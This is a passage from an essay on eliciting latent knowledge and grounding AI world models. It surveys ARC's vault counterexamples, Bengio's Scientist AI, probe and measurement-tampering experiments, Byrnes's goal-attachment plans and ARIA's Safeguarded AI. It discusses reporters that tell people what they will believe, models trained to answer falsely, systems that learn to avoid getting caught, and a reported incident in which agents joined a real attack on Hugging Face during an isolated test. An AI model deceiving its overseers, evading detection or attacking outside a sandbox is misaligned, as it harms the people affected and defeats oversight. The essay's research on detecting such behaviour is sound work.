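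Developers could penalise computation time instead. The predictor has already computed what is happening in the vault, and a direct translator can reuse that work, while a human simulator has to infer a person's beliefs from the video. The penalty fails if those beliefs are easy to calculate in every training case. Christiano and colleagues consider this objection less decisive than their others, and think a well-chosen set of difficult cases might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

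Another penalty would discourage the reporter from using results that the predictor calculates late. Suppose a thief leaves a picture in front of the camera, and an hour later the picture tears and reveals an empty pedestal. A direct translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, but a human simulator also needs the predictor to work out the tear, because that is how people will find out. But a very careful thief might tamper with the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody could find out. In that case, the predictor works out what people will believe before it works out the theft, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

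People could also compare answers across cases and penalize inconsistencies. If two thefts are almost identical except that the picture tears in only one, a human simulator will report only that theft, which would look suspicious to anyone who saw both answers. A reporter could learn to make its false answers consistent, though that might take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues admit that their argument against this penalty is "very far from watertight".

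The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new proposals. Some entrants suggested checking whether a reporter helps predict people, as a human simulator should. This check could fail, according to the center's *ELK prize results*, because training might produce an obfuscated human simulator, whose workings are so scrambled that it does badly on the test. Unscrambling it could be harder than building a model of people from scratch.

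These counterexamples show that the penalties are not guaranteed to work, but they do not show how often training would produce a human simulator in practice. *Prizes for ELK proposals* likewise describes the problem as unsolved in the worst case but says such cases might never arise.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* tries to distinguish two reasons why a predictor might expect the camera to show a diamond: the diamond will stay in the vault, or someone will make it look that way. In the 1,000 labelled cases, the predicted image depends on the part of the world model that represents the diamond. In the 50 later cases, it depends on the part that represents the thief's picture. Detecting this change would not require knowing what either part meant. A detector might also raise an alarm when the owner installed a new camera, so people would have to investigate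 each alarm.

### Whether a small dataset could teach too much

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a 2022 response to ARC, asks what would follow if someone solved the problem. It imagines an automated method that takes a predictor and a finite set of easy cases with correct labels, and returns a reporter with two properties:

- **Safety:** it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may answer "no" when the true answer is "yes".
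- **Generalization:** it correctly answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A reporter can be safe by always answering "no", or be right about some new cases by always answering "yes". A method with both properties is much more powerful because it can be used repeatedly. Suppose it starts with 1,000 easy cases and answers "yes" to ten others. Those ten answers must be correct, so people can add them to the dataset and run the method again on 1,010 cases. As long as they keep finding predictors that calculate something useful about the remaining cases, the process can continue until it has covered them all.

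The response argues that this is too good to be true, because some of those cases would force people to reconsider what their words mean. One example from the discussion of the argument is an operation that turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy, but it starves because its body can no longer use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be just as good as the original. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not have included either case in the dataset. To treat the two differently, a method would need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, which a set of plain facts about ordinary cases does not contain.

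The argument is informal and does not prove that the repeated process would reach every case. Its proponents say they have not found a formal impossibility result. They claim only that no automated method could safely find people's concepts in a network from such a limited dataset, not that people could never find them.

One reply is that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" when a case stretches the meaning of "diamond" or "healthy", and the system could choose plans for which the answer is a clear "yes". Proponents of the argument object that recognising when a concept no longer applies also requires knowledge of human values. That is true of the dog, which would pass every health check that its owner knew. But a cautious reporter could answer "ambiguous" in many more cases than necessary, including every case with mirror-image molecules, and still be useful for protecting diamonds.

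Another reply is to question the premise that useful predictors are always available. If "healthy" has no settled meaning in some of the remaining cases, we have little reason to expect any predictor to calculate something that settles it, and the process might stop there. The surprising conclusion then depends on a premise that is also surprising, so it is little evidence about methods that work only on clear cases.

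A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* offers a simpler argument that does not involve repetition. Two worlds could have the same labels for all the easy cases, and the method could have the same information in both, but the correct answer to one new case could differ. A method guaranteed to be safe in both worlds has to answer "no" to that case. In the vault, a particular internal variable could track the diamond in one world and the diamond's image in the other, and the 1,000 labels would fit both.

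Labels are never enough by themselves, so a method also needs an assumption, for example that the human concept is a natural latent or that the simpler reporter is the right one. The method will usually work if that assumption is usually true.

The original argument also doesn't apply to a method that is only usually safe. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of adding a wrong answer to the dataset. The chance of 100 rounds without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and any errors would become training data for later rounds. Such a method could extend a dataset a little, but nobody could safely repeat it until it answered everything.

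### Withholding knowledge without lying

Yoshua Bengio thinks LawZero's Scientist AI can be trusted without a full solution to ELK. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he treats its Predictor as a classifier that sorts statements into true, false and unknown. The classifier learns from statements whose truth is certain, and contextualization separates these from mere claims. Bengio argues that with enough data and computation, it will learn to recognise what follows from what it has been given.

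The classifier might still generalise too narrowly. In the worst case, it would label a statement true only if people could have deduced it themselves, and "unknown" otherwise. On this view, the Predictor may leave out information it has learned, but its confident answers would be correct.

Most questions about harm concern uncertain events, so Bengio proposes asking about their probabilities. Whether a thief will take the diamond tomorrow is uncertain, but the statement "the posterior probability of a theft is below 1%" is either true or false, because the data and the prior determine the posterior. The system can carry out the plan if the Predictor confidently answers "true", and does nothing if it answers "unknown". This would be safe in all 50 cases with fooled cameras as long as the Predictor answered "unknown" or "false" in each.

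But the Predictor has to use "theft" in its ordinary sense. Suppose it has learned to use the word only for thefts that somebody would discover. When a thief fools the camera completely, the Predictor can then assign a very low probability to theft. That answer is correct in the learned sense of the word, but it will badly mislead people who take the word in its ordinary sense. Bengio's distinction between withholding and lying doesn't help here, because the Predictor is neither uncertain nor, in the learned sense, wrong.

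Bengio and colleagues recognise that wording alone does not fix what a statement means, and they require the broader pattern of evidence in the dataset to anchor its meaning. Where the anchoring is weak, they want the Predictor to give an uncertain answer or none. However, a Predictor that has learned the wrong meaning may be unable to detect that the anchoring is weak, so developers would need some other way to find out.

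Bengio and colleagues expect the model to learn the intended meaning because that meaning explains more of the data. For theft, the data would include thefts that people discovered years later, confessions, and accounts of how forgers work. But no record would distinguish the two meanings for a kind of deception that nobody has ever uncovered.

When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might prove hardest, he said the meanings of latent variables might drift. He has arguments against this but can't rule it out, and suggests testing whether the Predictor's meanings match those of an ordinary language model. Such a test could catch a Predictor that confused theft with borrowing. It would be less useful for the perfect theft, because the language model may also give the answer that a person who had seen the video would give.

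Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might have knowledge it cannot express in language. They argue that their safety bound does not require a full solution to ELK. But the bound is open to the same doubt as the mental-health chatbot, because a single cause, here a wrong meaning for "theft", could produce many harmful errors.

### Experiments with hidden answers

Because researchers cannot directly test a reporter on questions nobody can answer, they can instead use questions whose answers they know but withhold during training.

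Alex Mallen and colleagues did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on the models' internal activity for prompts without "Bob" and tested them on prompts with "Bob". The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between the two kinds of prompt, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

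For example, suppose a model's own answers pick out the true statement from a random pair 90% of the time without Bob and 30% of the time with him. A probe that recovered 75% of that 60-point difference would gain 45 points, so it would be right 75% of the time with Bob. The result is good evidence that a network can represent the correct answer while giving a different one. But the models had learned to answer correctly before the researchers taught them Bob's errors, and the questions used familiar human concepts, so the experiment did not test a network whose ontology differed from ours.

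*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, is closer to the vault example. Each case comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, and the task is to tell real successes from cases where something has tampered with all the measurements. The researchers' methods did better than simple alternatives on most of the four datasets but still made errors.

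Later tests of probes gave mixed results. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on more realistic deception. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 flags would be false.

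In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Patrick Haller and colleagues changed the form of statements without changing their meaning, for instance by adding typos or rewording them. The less a statement resembled the models' training data, the worse the probes distinguished truth from falsehood. A typo should not make a direct translator less accurate, so these probes had evidently picked up something that depends on familiar wording as well as truth.

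Training on easy questions does not reliably prepare a model for hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), by Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues, rated questions by how often many language models answered them correctly. Training on either easy or hard questions did not consistently improve results across the full range of difficulty. Even the hard questions could be checked, since the researchers had an answer to every one. But if a method struggles to get from easy questions to hard ones, there is little reason to trust it on questions with no known answer.

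### When the verified answers are wrong

Even the checkable cases may have the wrong labels. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI systems. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains it, published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. People can check answers unusually well in mathematics, so this error rate should concern anyone who plans to verify facts about medicine or economics.

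In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that people had screened for quality. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit covered only tasks that AI models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the set. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so these flaws should be more common in the audited tasks than in the rest. The 82 or so flawed tasks are about 16% of the full set, and the audit doesn't show how many of the other tasks have errors, such as tests that accept wrong solutions.

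How much such errors matter depends partly on whether they follow a pattern. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in some datasets, while in others one false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

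Comparing the correct answer with just one wrong answer can exaggerate a model's preference for the truth. Suppose a model only copies the frequencies in its training data, and a problem has 12 possible wrong answers. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4%, so it appears to strongly prefer the truth in this comparison. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible wrong answers together, which gives a model that only copies frequencies a score of 50%.

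With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the correct answer 59% of this probability. The usual comparison with a single wrong answer favoured the correct answer 87% of the time, which greatly exaggerates the preference. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was 49%, so training favoured neither the truth nor the rule. The result was similar in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

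Errors can also vary and still be predictable. In another dataset, the wrong answer differed from the correct one by an amount that depended on the last digit of a number in the problem. The correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45% in the larger models, although the correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the data. Krestnikov could not determine whether the models had moved towards the false pattern or just become less confident about the arithmetic.

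An earlier version of the paper claimed that models prefer the truth because true answers are easier to compress. Krestnikov withdrew the experiments that seemed to support this after finding that their results came from the measurement method. The remaining results show only a slight preference for the truth over unpredictable errors, and usually none over consistent ones. When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by three to two, the models favoured the error in 72% of pairs. The models were small and the subject was mostly arithmetic, so larger systems with more varied data may behave differently.

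People's mistakes about the vault are consistent, so asking more people would not correct them, as with Sagredo's well water. If three checkers each make independent errors 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but a picture that fools one of them will probably fool all three.

Opening some of the vaults would be more informative. If thieves have fooled the camera in 5% of cases, as in the example, opening 60 vaults at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one theft that the video missed. Developers could then check whether their reporter had answered correctly in that case. For questions where inspection is impossible, they would have to assume that the reporter works the same way it did for the vaults they opened.

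## If the concepts match, does safe behaviour follow?

A fraudster needs an accurate concept of honesty, because fraud depends on predicting what an honest person would say and what the victim will believe. An AI system could also represent honesty and injury as people do and still choose plans that deceive or injure people. Matching concepts let people name a goal or a danger, but something else has to make the system pursue the goal or avoid the danger.

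Ruthenis's *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests attaching the system's goals to a concept that engineers have located, or training a new decision-making component on the world model. Engineers could also give the system no goals and only use the world model to predict what would happen, including any harm. The essay notes that a world model used by itself would stay as capable as it was when engineers extracted it.

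A system with goals needs a target, and the essay's candidates, which include human values, the process by which people work out their values, and corrigibility (accepting correction), are harder to find than toxic fumes. The essay concedes that people may be too incoherent and philosophically confused for "human values" to refer to anything definite. It is most confident about another target, which is for the system to do what its instructions mean. If engineers can translate the system's concepts into ours, they must have a method for translating between ontologies. They could build that method into the system so that it translates our instructions into its own concepts. The system would then serve whoever gives the instructions, which the essay calls potentially dangerous.

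### Videos labelled for human flourishing

Steven Byrnes has worked out one way to attach a goal to a concept, for systems that learn roughly as brains do. People label a large number of YouTube videos second by second, marking good examples of human flourishing and moments when somebody says "human flourishing". Developers use the labels to train a classifier on the system's internal activity as it watches the videos. They then freeze the classifier and use its output as the system's reward, the number that training teaches the system to increase. Plans that more strongly activate the system's concept of human flourishing get more reward.

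Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) describes a more direct version. Engineers would find the activity that corresponds to "human flourishing", give it a very high value and set the value of everything else to zero. The value of a plan is then roughly a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it. Suppose flourishing has a value of 10 and makes up 70% of the plan "open a clinic", which therefore scores 7. "Recharge the battery" scores 0, but "recharge the battery in order to open a clinic" might score 5, so the system could still choose to recharge.

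The engineers might have found the wrong concept. If the activity they chose represents somebody saying "human flourishing" in a video, a plan to film people reading the phrase aloud could score 9 and beat the clinic. Byrnes proposes checking when the activity occurs and what it connects to before changing its value. The facts in a reference world-model could help with these checks.

Byrnes argues that a system with the right concept would not cheat by persuading itself that everybody is flourishing. Somebody who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up would not try to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they would judge that self-deception by their present values, under which a paper circle is worthless. A commenter replied that somebody who already thinks the moon is a paper circle will protect the paper and see no reason to change.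 Judging by present values would therefore preserve a mistaken goal as well as a correct one, so it helps only if the goal is already attached to the right concept.

A further difficulty, which Byrnes calls the first-person problem, is that even a perfect concept of deception does not determine which behaviour it should govern. Suppose the videos show Alice deceiving Bob, and the classifier learns exactly what people mean by deception. If developers give deception a strongly negative value, the system might try to stop people from deceiving each other, perhaps by drastic means, when the developers only wanted the system itself not to deceive anyone. They could label the system's own actions instead, but they would have to let it act, and they would label only the lies they caught. The system might then learn to avoid getting caught.

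Developers could keep adjusting the system's goals after deployment instead of freezing them, but continued training also teaches a system to exploit errors in its reward. Byrnes gives the example of a system that wins people's approval by kidnapping their families. Freezing the goals avoids this kind of learning, but leaves the system with a concept that stays fixed while the world changes. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023, partly for this reason.

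### Where the usual associations come apart

Byrnes describes a concept such as helpfulness as a bundle of associations. Nearly all of them agree in ordinary cases, but they can conflict in unusual ones. His example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith.

| What usually goes with helping | Mending a neighbour's bicycle | Deconverting the believer |
|---|---|---|
| The person asked for it | Yes | No |
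| It fits the person's deepest commitments | Yes | No |
| The person ends up happier | Yes | Yes |
| The person is grateful later | Yes | Yes |

Suppose one system gives the first two associations a weight of 0.3 each and the last two 0.2 each. It scores mending the bicycle at 1 and the deconversion at 0.4. Another system gives the first two 0.2 each and the last two 0.3 each, so it scores the bicycle at 1 and the deconversion at 0.6. If all four associations agreed in every labelled video, the labels would fit both systems perfectly, but the first system would leave the believer alone and the second might try to deconvert them.

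People disagree about this case too, but a person can think about it from several angles, notice how each version feels, and arrive at a view. Byrnes doubts that a system with a frozen concept would do anything similar. Depending on its code, it might form a preference almost at random, or reject every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that have no value attached, and so become indifferent to the matter.

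He thinks people underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When we ask whether a strange future counts as flourishing, we consult our own sense of what is good, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. A system that has learned only the associations cannot consult that sense.

Commenters objected that current language models already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases. One guessed that Claude Opus 4, a language model from Anthropic, would agree with Byrnes's considered moral judgements more closely than most people would. Byrnes replied that internet text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so few of the cases we can think of are new to these models. This is a fair point about tests people devise, but it also makes his claim hard to test. The commenters' evidence still shows that a system can learn much more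 about "flourishing" than a classifier trained on labelled videos would.

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could detect when a system has reached the edge of a concept. For example, the classifiers for "helpful" and "honest" might suddenly disagree, or the system's estimates might become very uncertain. He has no good answer to what should happen next. The program could block any plan that raises an alarm, but if this stopped the system from doing anything useful, developers would probably make the alarm less sensitive until the system worked again. The program could instead pause the system and ask people to decide, but they might have nothing to look at except billions of numbers.

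The developers could also train the system to ask for clarification, so that it would use its full abilities to explain the case. But it can be unclear what counts as asking for clarification, for example if the supervisor is drunk or dead, or if the system asks a leading question. Some researchers expect a system that is trying to be helpful to correct its errors in such cases by itself, since people would want it to. Byrnes leans towards thinking it would not, because an error in the system's idea of what people want would also affect how it looks for errors.

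### When the ontology changes

A goal can also lose its meaning when the system improves its world model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. In one of his examples, programmers tell an agent to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which they define by the motion of atoms. The agent then adopts a more accurate quantum model that may not refer to atoms, which would leave its goal undefined.

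Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a thermometer reading, because the inputs stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the temperature of the room, and an agent whose goal is a certain reading might tamper with the thermometer. He would define the goal in a model that people understand, then translate it into the agent's other models before switching the agent on.

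His translation for the corridor, described earlier, gives the probability φ(r | s) that location s in the new model corresponds to location r in the old one. A utility function U₀ assigns each old location a number for how desirable it is. The new utility of s is the average

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U₀(r),

where the sum covers all the old locations. De Blanc's agent wants to stand at the right end. The second goal below is an addition, to show what happens in the middle.

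| Goal in the four-location model | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand second from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The right end of the old corridor corresponds to the right end of the new one, as most people would expect. For the second goal, the new middle location gets half credit because it corresponds about equally well to each of the two old middle locations.

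De Blanc mentions that someone might instead, at a stretch, want the agent to stop one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than expected. That would be correct if the agent were powered by a cable fixed at the left end and only three steps long. Three steps were enough to reach the right end of the old corridor, but in the new one the translated goal would send the agent to the fifth location and pull out the plug. The utility function recorded which location the programmers wanted but not why, so no translation of it could recover the reason.

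The method is impractical for large models, and its search reached different translations from different starting points. De Blanc leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when the models are continuous. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes.

The history of heat suggests that people use their reasons for having a goal to translate it into new concepts. Suppose somebody in 1790 wanted a stone to keep its heat. A translation based on structure might turn this into a goal about the stone's energy or its entropy. If the person wanted to warm a bed with the stone, the better translation would be about how warm it stays and how much energy it gives off over the night, but choosing that translation requires knowing what the stone is for.

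Some researchers hope to avoid these crises by finding concepts precise enough to survive any change of ontology. Byrnes points out that such a concept would have to stay precise both in the present world and in every future the system could bring about. It would also have to be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly, and useful enough to help protect people from other dangerous systems. He does not know of any concept that meets all three conditions.

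### Emulated minds and the source of human values

Engineers could have a system work out what people would value in each new case, instead of giving it fixed values. Byrnes and John Wentworth disagree about whether this is possible without building a whole human-like mind. Their example is again a person deciding whether to care about ems (human minds running as software).

Wentworth argues that an AI system can answer this without human drives, as long as it models human reasoning well enough to predict how much people would come to value an em. Byrnes replies that deciding whether to care about ems uses the same mental activities as making sense of any confusing topic, or even proving a theorem. The model of human reasoning would therefore be a complete human-like AI, with a second AI built around it to query it. The outer AI would be redundant if the inner one never wanted to do anything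 bad or stupid, and otherwise might not be able to recognise the mistake and stop it.

Wentworth wants the outer system because he expects human reasoning to fail on hard practical problems. He imagines someone who designs a cheap fusion generator to power a house and never asks whether other people could use the design to make a bomb. The inventor may have good values and still cause a disaster by overlooking a question about how the world works. A system that copied the inventor's whole way of thinking would overlook it too. Wentworth therefore wants to combine human values with better-than-human reasoning, which requires separating those values from human reasoning.

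Byrnes thinks that training inventors and having teams look for unintended consequences would reduce such mistakes. No AI system will be omniscient either, so some mistakes will remain whatever the design. Wentworth replies that as AI systems design machines further beyond human understanding, the systems must also get better at noticing problems.

The generator is a good example for Wentworth because the inventor already knows that bombs are bad and is missing only a fact, which another system could supply. The em is a better example for Byrnes because someone could know every fact about how ems work and still have to decide whether their pain matters. People may also change their values by reasoning about them. A commenter on a later essay by Byrnes notes that almost nobody objected to slavery for most of history, and argues that people came to extend their compassion partly through explicit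 argument. If so, a module that contained only our immediate reactions would have missed this change.

An experiment could help distinguish the two views. Researchers could collect people's first reactions to a set of unfamiliar moral cases, then give them the relevant facts and a week to discuss the cases. If a simple model could predict the final verdicts from the first reactions and the facts alone, that would support Wentworth. Byrnes's view would gain support if the model also had to include the arguments people found persuasive.

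### A predictor that is indifferent to morality

LawZero gives its Predictor no values, which avoids the problem of giving it good ones. It calls this indifference "a feature rather than a bug", because a predictor that preferred some outcomes would have an incentive to distort its answers. People make the moral judgements outside the network by marking which outcomes count as harmful. The guardrail then withholds answers that would raise the probability of those outcomes too much.

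A list of harms has an advantage over a goal attached to something inside a network, because anybody with access to the list can read it, object to an entry and ask for a change. But the system's designers write the list, and the Predictor would apply a bad list as reliably as a good one. If a government listed "public unrest" as a harm, the guardrail could withhold true answers about corruption.

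The list might also leave something out. Suppose it covers deaths and serious injuries to people, and a water company asks how well a cheap chemical would clear the weed from a lake. The guardrail estimates that answering would raise the risk of a listed harm from 1% to 1.02%. That is a rise of 0.02 in the log-odds, well below a threshold of 0.1, so the system answers. But using the chemical also raises the chance of losing all the fish from 5% to 90%. The Predictor would have given these figures if asked, but the guardrail checks only listed harms. If the list had included the fish, the rise in log-odds would have been 5.1. A more accurate Predictor would not help, because the error is in the list.

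A broader entry, such as "serious damage to anything that matters", would cover the fish, but the Predictor would then have to estimate what matters. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false, which may exclude claims about what matters. The designers could instead write "damage that most people would object to", because whether most people would object is a question of fact. The Predictor would then be forecasting opinions, and people may have no settled opinion about a new case such as an em.

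A longer list of harms creates another problem if the guardrail treats the whole list as one event. Suppose there is already a 50% chance that at least one of the listed harms will occur, and answering adds an independent 1% chance of an epidemic. The total rises only to 50.5%, an increase of 0.02 in the log-odds, so the answer passes. If the guardrail checked the epidemic separately, and the epidemic's earlier risk was one in a million, the log-odds would rise by 9.2. Designers would therefore need to check rare catastrophes separately from common harms.

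Even with a perfect list, the safety argument would not cover every harm. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes that result from too little data or computation. Their argument that dangerous Predictors are rare also applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A single wrong dose might kill a patient, and the argument gives no reason to think that Predictors which would make that error are rare.

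The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse. If the list includes poisoning, the guardrail may stop an outsider who asks how to make a toxin, but it would not stop someone who controls the system, since they can delete that entry.

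## Can these approaches be ready before more capable systems?

None of the four approaches is finished, and AI systems are improving in the meantime. The best-documented attempt to turn one of the approaches into working tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It follows the framework of world models, specifications and verifiers, whose lead author, David Dalrymple, was the programme's first director. ARIA has since cancelled two parts of the programme because AI systems improved faster than it had expected.

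### ARIA's change of course

ARIA originally divided the programme into tools, machine learning and applications. The tools would include languages for writing world models and software for checking proofs. According to the funding calls on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a single nonprofit would get £18 million to develop the machine learning. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would then work on applications. ARIA hoped that successful examples in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify its safety.

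In November 2025, ARIA stopped the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. A colleague he mentioned this to suggested stopping at once.

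ARIA later dropped the next phase of applications in physical systems too, for a different reason. That phase was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. So although ARIA expected AI companies to do the machine learning for it, it no longer expected them to wait for a gatekeeper before releasing such AI.

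Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, is now its director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. Ammann's new thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million to the tools. Ammann observes that AI agents write software much faster than anyone can verify it, and wants them to produce proofs along with the software so that people can rely on it in critical infrastructure. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects. Dalrymple's favourite example is a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems, whose communications have moved from dedicated wires to the internet.

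A verified firewall would be valuable, but it does little to ground an AI system's world model, because its proof is about packets and addresses and doesn't have to represent concepts like injury or honesty. The work on tools is more relevant to grounding. ARIA is funding 22 theory projects that should together produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Ammann wants these languages to describe systems that combine software with physical processes, and to represent both known probabilities and cases where the probabilities are unknown.

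The programme has delivered some early results. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with companies to test applications. But according to the thesis, the programme is still building its main toolkit, and the thesis reports no certified AI system in use. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives planned lengths of 27 and 30 months for the projects on infrastructure and user interfaces. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after that.

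### How fast AI systems are improving

Dalrymple's evidence of rapid progress includes measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task that the system completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon had doubled about every seven months. At that rate it would have reached only about 146 minutes, so Dalrymple had good reason to be surprised.

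The same METR publication gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are a little longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires an 80% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

The table shows what these rates would mean for a three-year research project that starts when the horizon is 16 hours.

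| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth | Horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.1 | 35 times | 14 working weeks |
| 4 months | 9 | 512 times | 4 working years |
| 89 days | 12.3 | about 5,000 times | 40 working years |

The starting value is uncertain. METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March it had also corrected an error, and the correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. An error of that size matters little here, because a horizon that doubles every four months grows enough to offset a 20% reduction in less than six weeks. The doubling time matters far more, and nobody knows whether it will hold for three years.

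Task length is also only a rough guide to when people will need grounded world models, because it doesn't measure how hard the results are to check. A system might take a month to find a proof that a computer can check in a second. But a chatbot can write bad medical advice in seconds, and the patient may have no way to tell that it is wrong. The patient needs a grounded system more than the mathematician does.

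Some of the need for these approaches already exists. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a real attack on the company Hugging Face during what was supposed to be an isolated cybersecurity test, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Forecasts for much more capable systems differ by decades. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, assuming such AI arrives this century. The institute has said that recent results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. A project that finishes in 2030 would be done two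 years after OpenAI's target date but twenty years before the date the median expert expects.

### What LawZero and Ruthenis say about their schedules

LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Its co-president, Sam Ramadori, could see it growing to 100 within a year and eventually to well over 300. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April that LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, which will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. The announcement does not give the size of that infrastructure or a date for any milestone.

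Bengio thinks that hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough to show that the idea works, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. He plans two kinds of experiment to persuade companies or governments to pay for a full-scale model. LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also further train larger existing models on contextualized data, to see whether they become less deceptive without becoming less capable. These larger models would be more useful, but the mathematical guarantees would not apply to them.

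LawZero has already had trouble measuring capability, because most of the openly available models it has tried do worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers trained them too closely on the benchmarks. If a model scores 80 and 10 of those points come from familiarity with the test, its score could fall to 70 after LawZero's training without the model becoming less capable. Researchers could check by giving a second copy the same amount of further training on ordinary text. If that copy also scores 70, contextualization did not cause the drop.

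The first products would be the process that contextualizes the data and a small guardrail, perhaps made from an existing model. Bengio says these could come quickly if LawZero finds enough engineers. He also wants to build an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees as the Predictor, but that might take "more years than months". The versions that could be ready soonest would therefore have the weakest guarantees.

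Thane Ruthenis has given a more definite timeline for the standalone symbolic world-model. In the 2025 *Research Agenda* he estimated three to five years if things go well, which means 2028 to 2030. He also said that less than a decade, or before 2035, "definitely seems realistic". He has far less funding than LawZero. He wrote that $40,000 would support him for a year, and that with $1 million a year he could hire ten people to explore ideas in parallel.

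Ruthenis based the longer estimate on his view that language models will improve slowly. If they improve quickly, he expects AI systems to become superhuman at mathematics before they become dangerous in general, and to do years of mathematical research in almost no time. This scenario now looks more plausible than it did in 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with machine-checkable proofs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

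But somebody has to state a problem precisely before a mathematician, human or AI, can solve it. By Ruthenis's account, only the first of his three problems had a well-developed theory, and he had not yet formalized the other two. Powerful AI mathematicians would help him most after he had formalized those two, unless the AIs were also good at formalizing problems.

### Who checks the work

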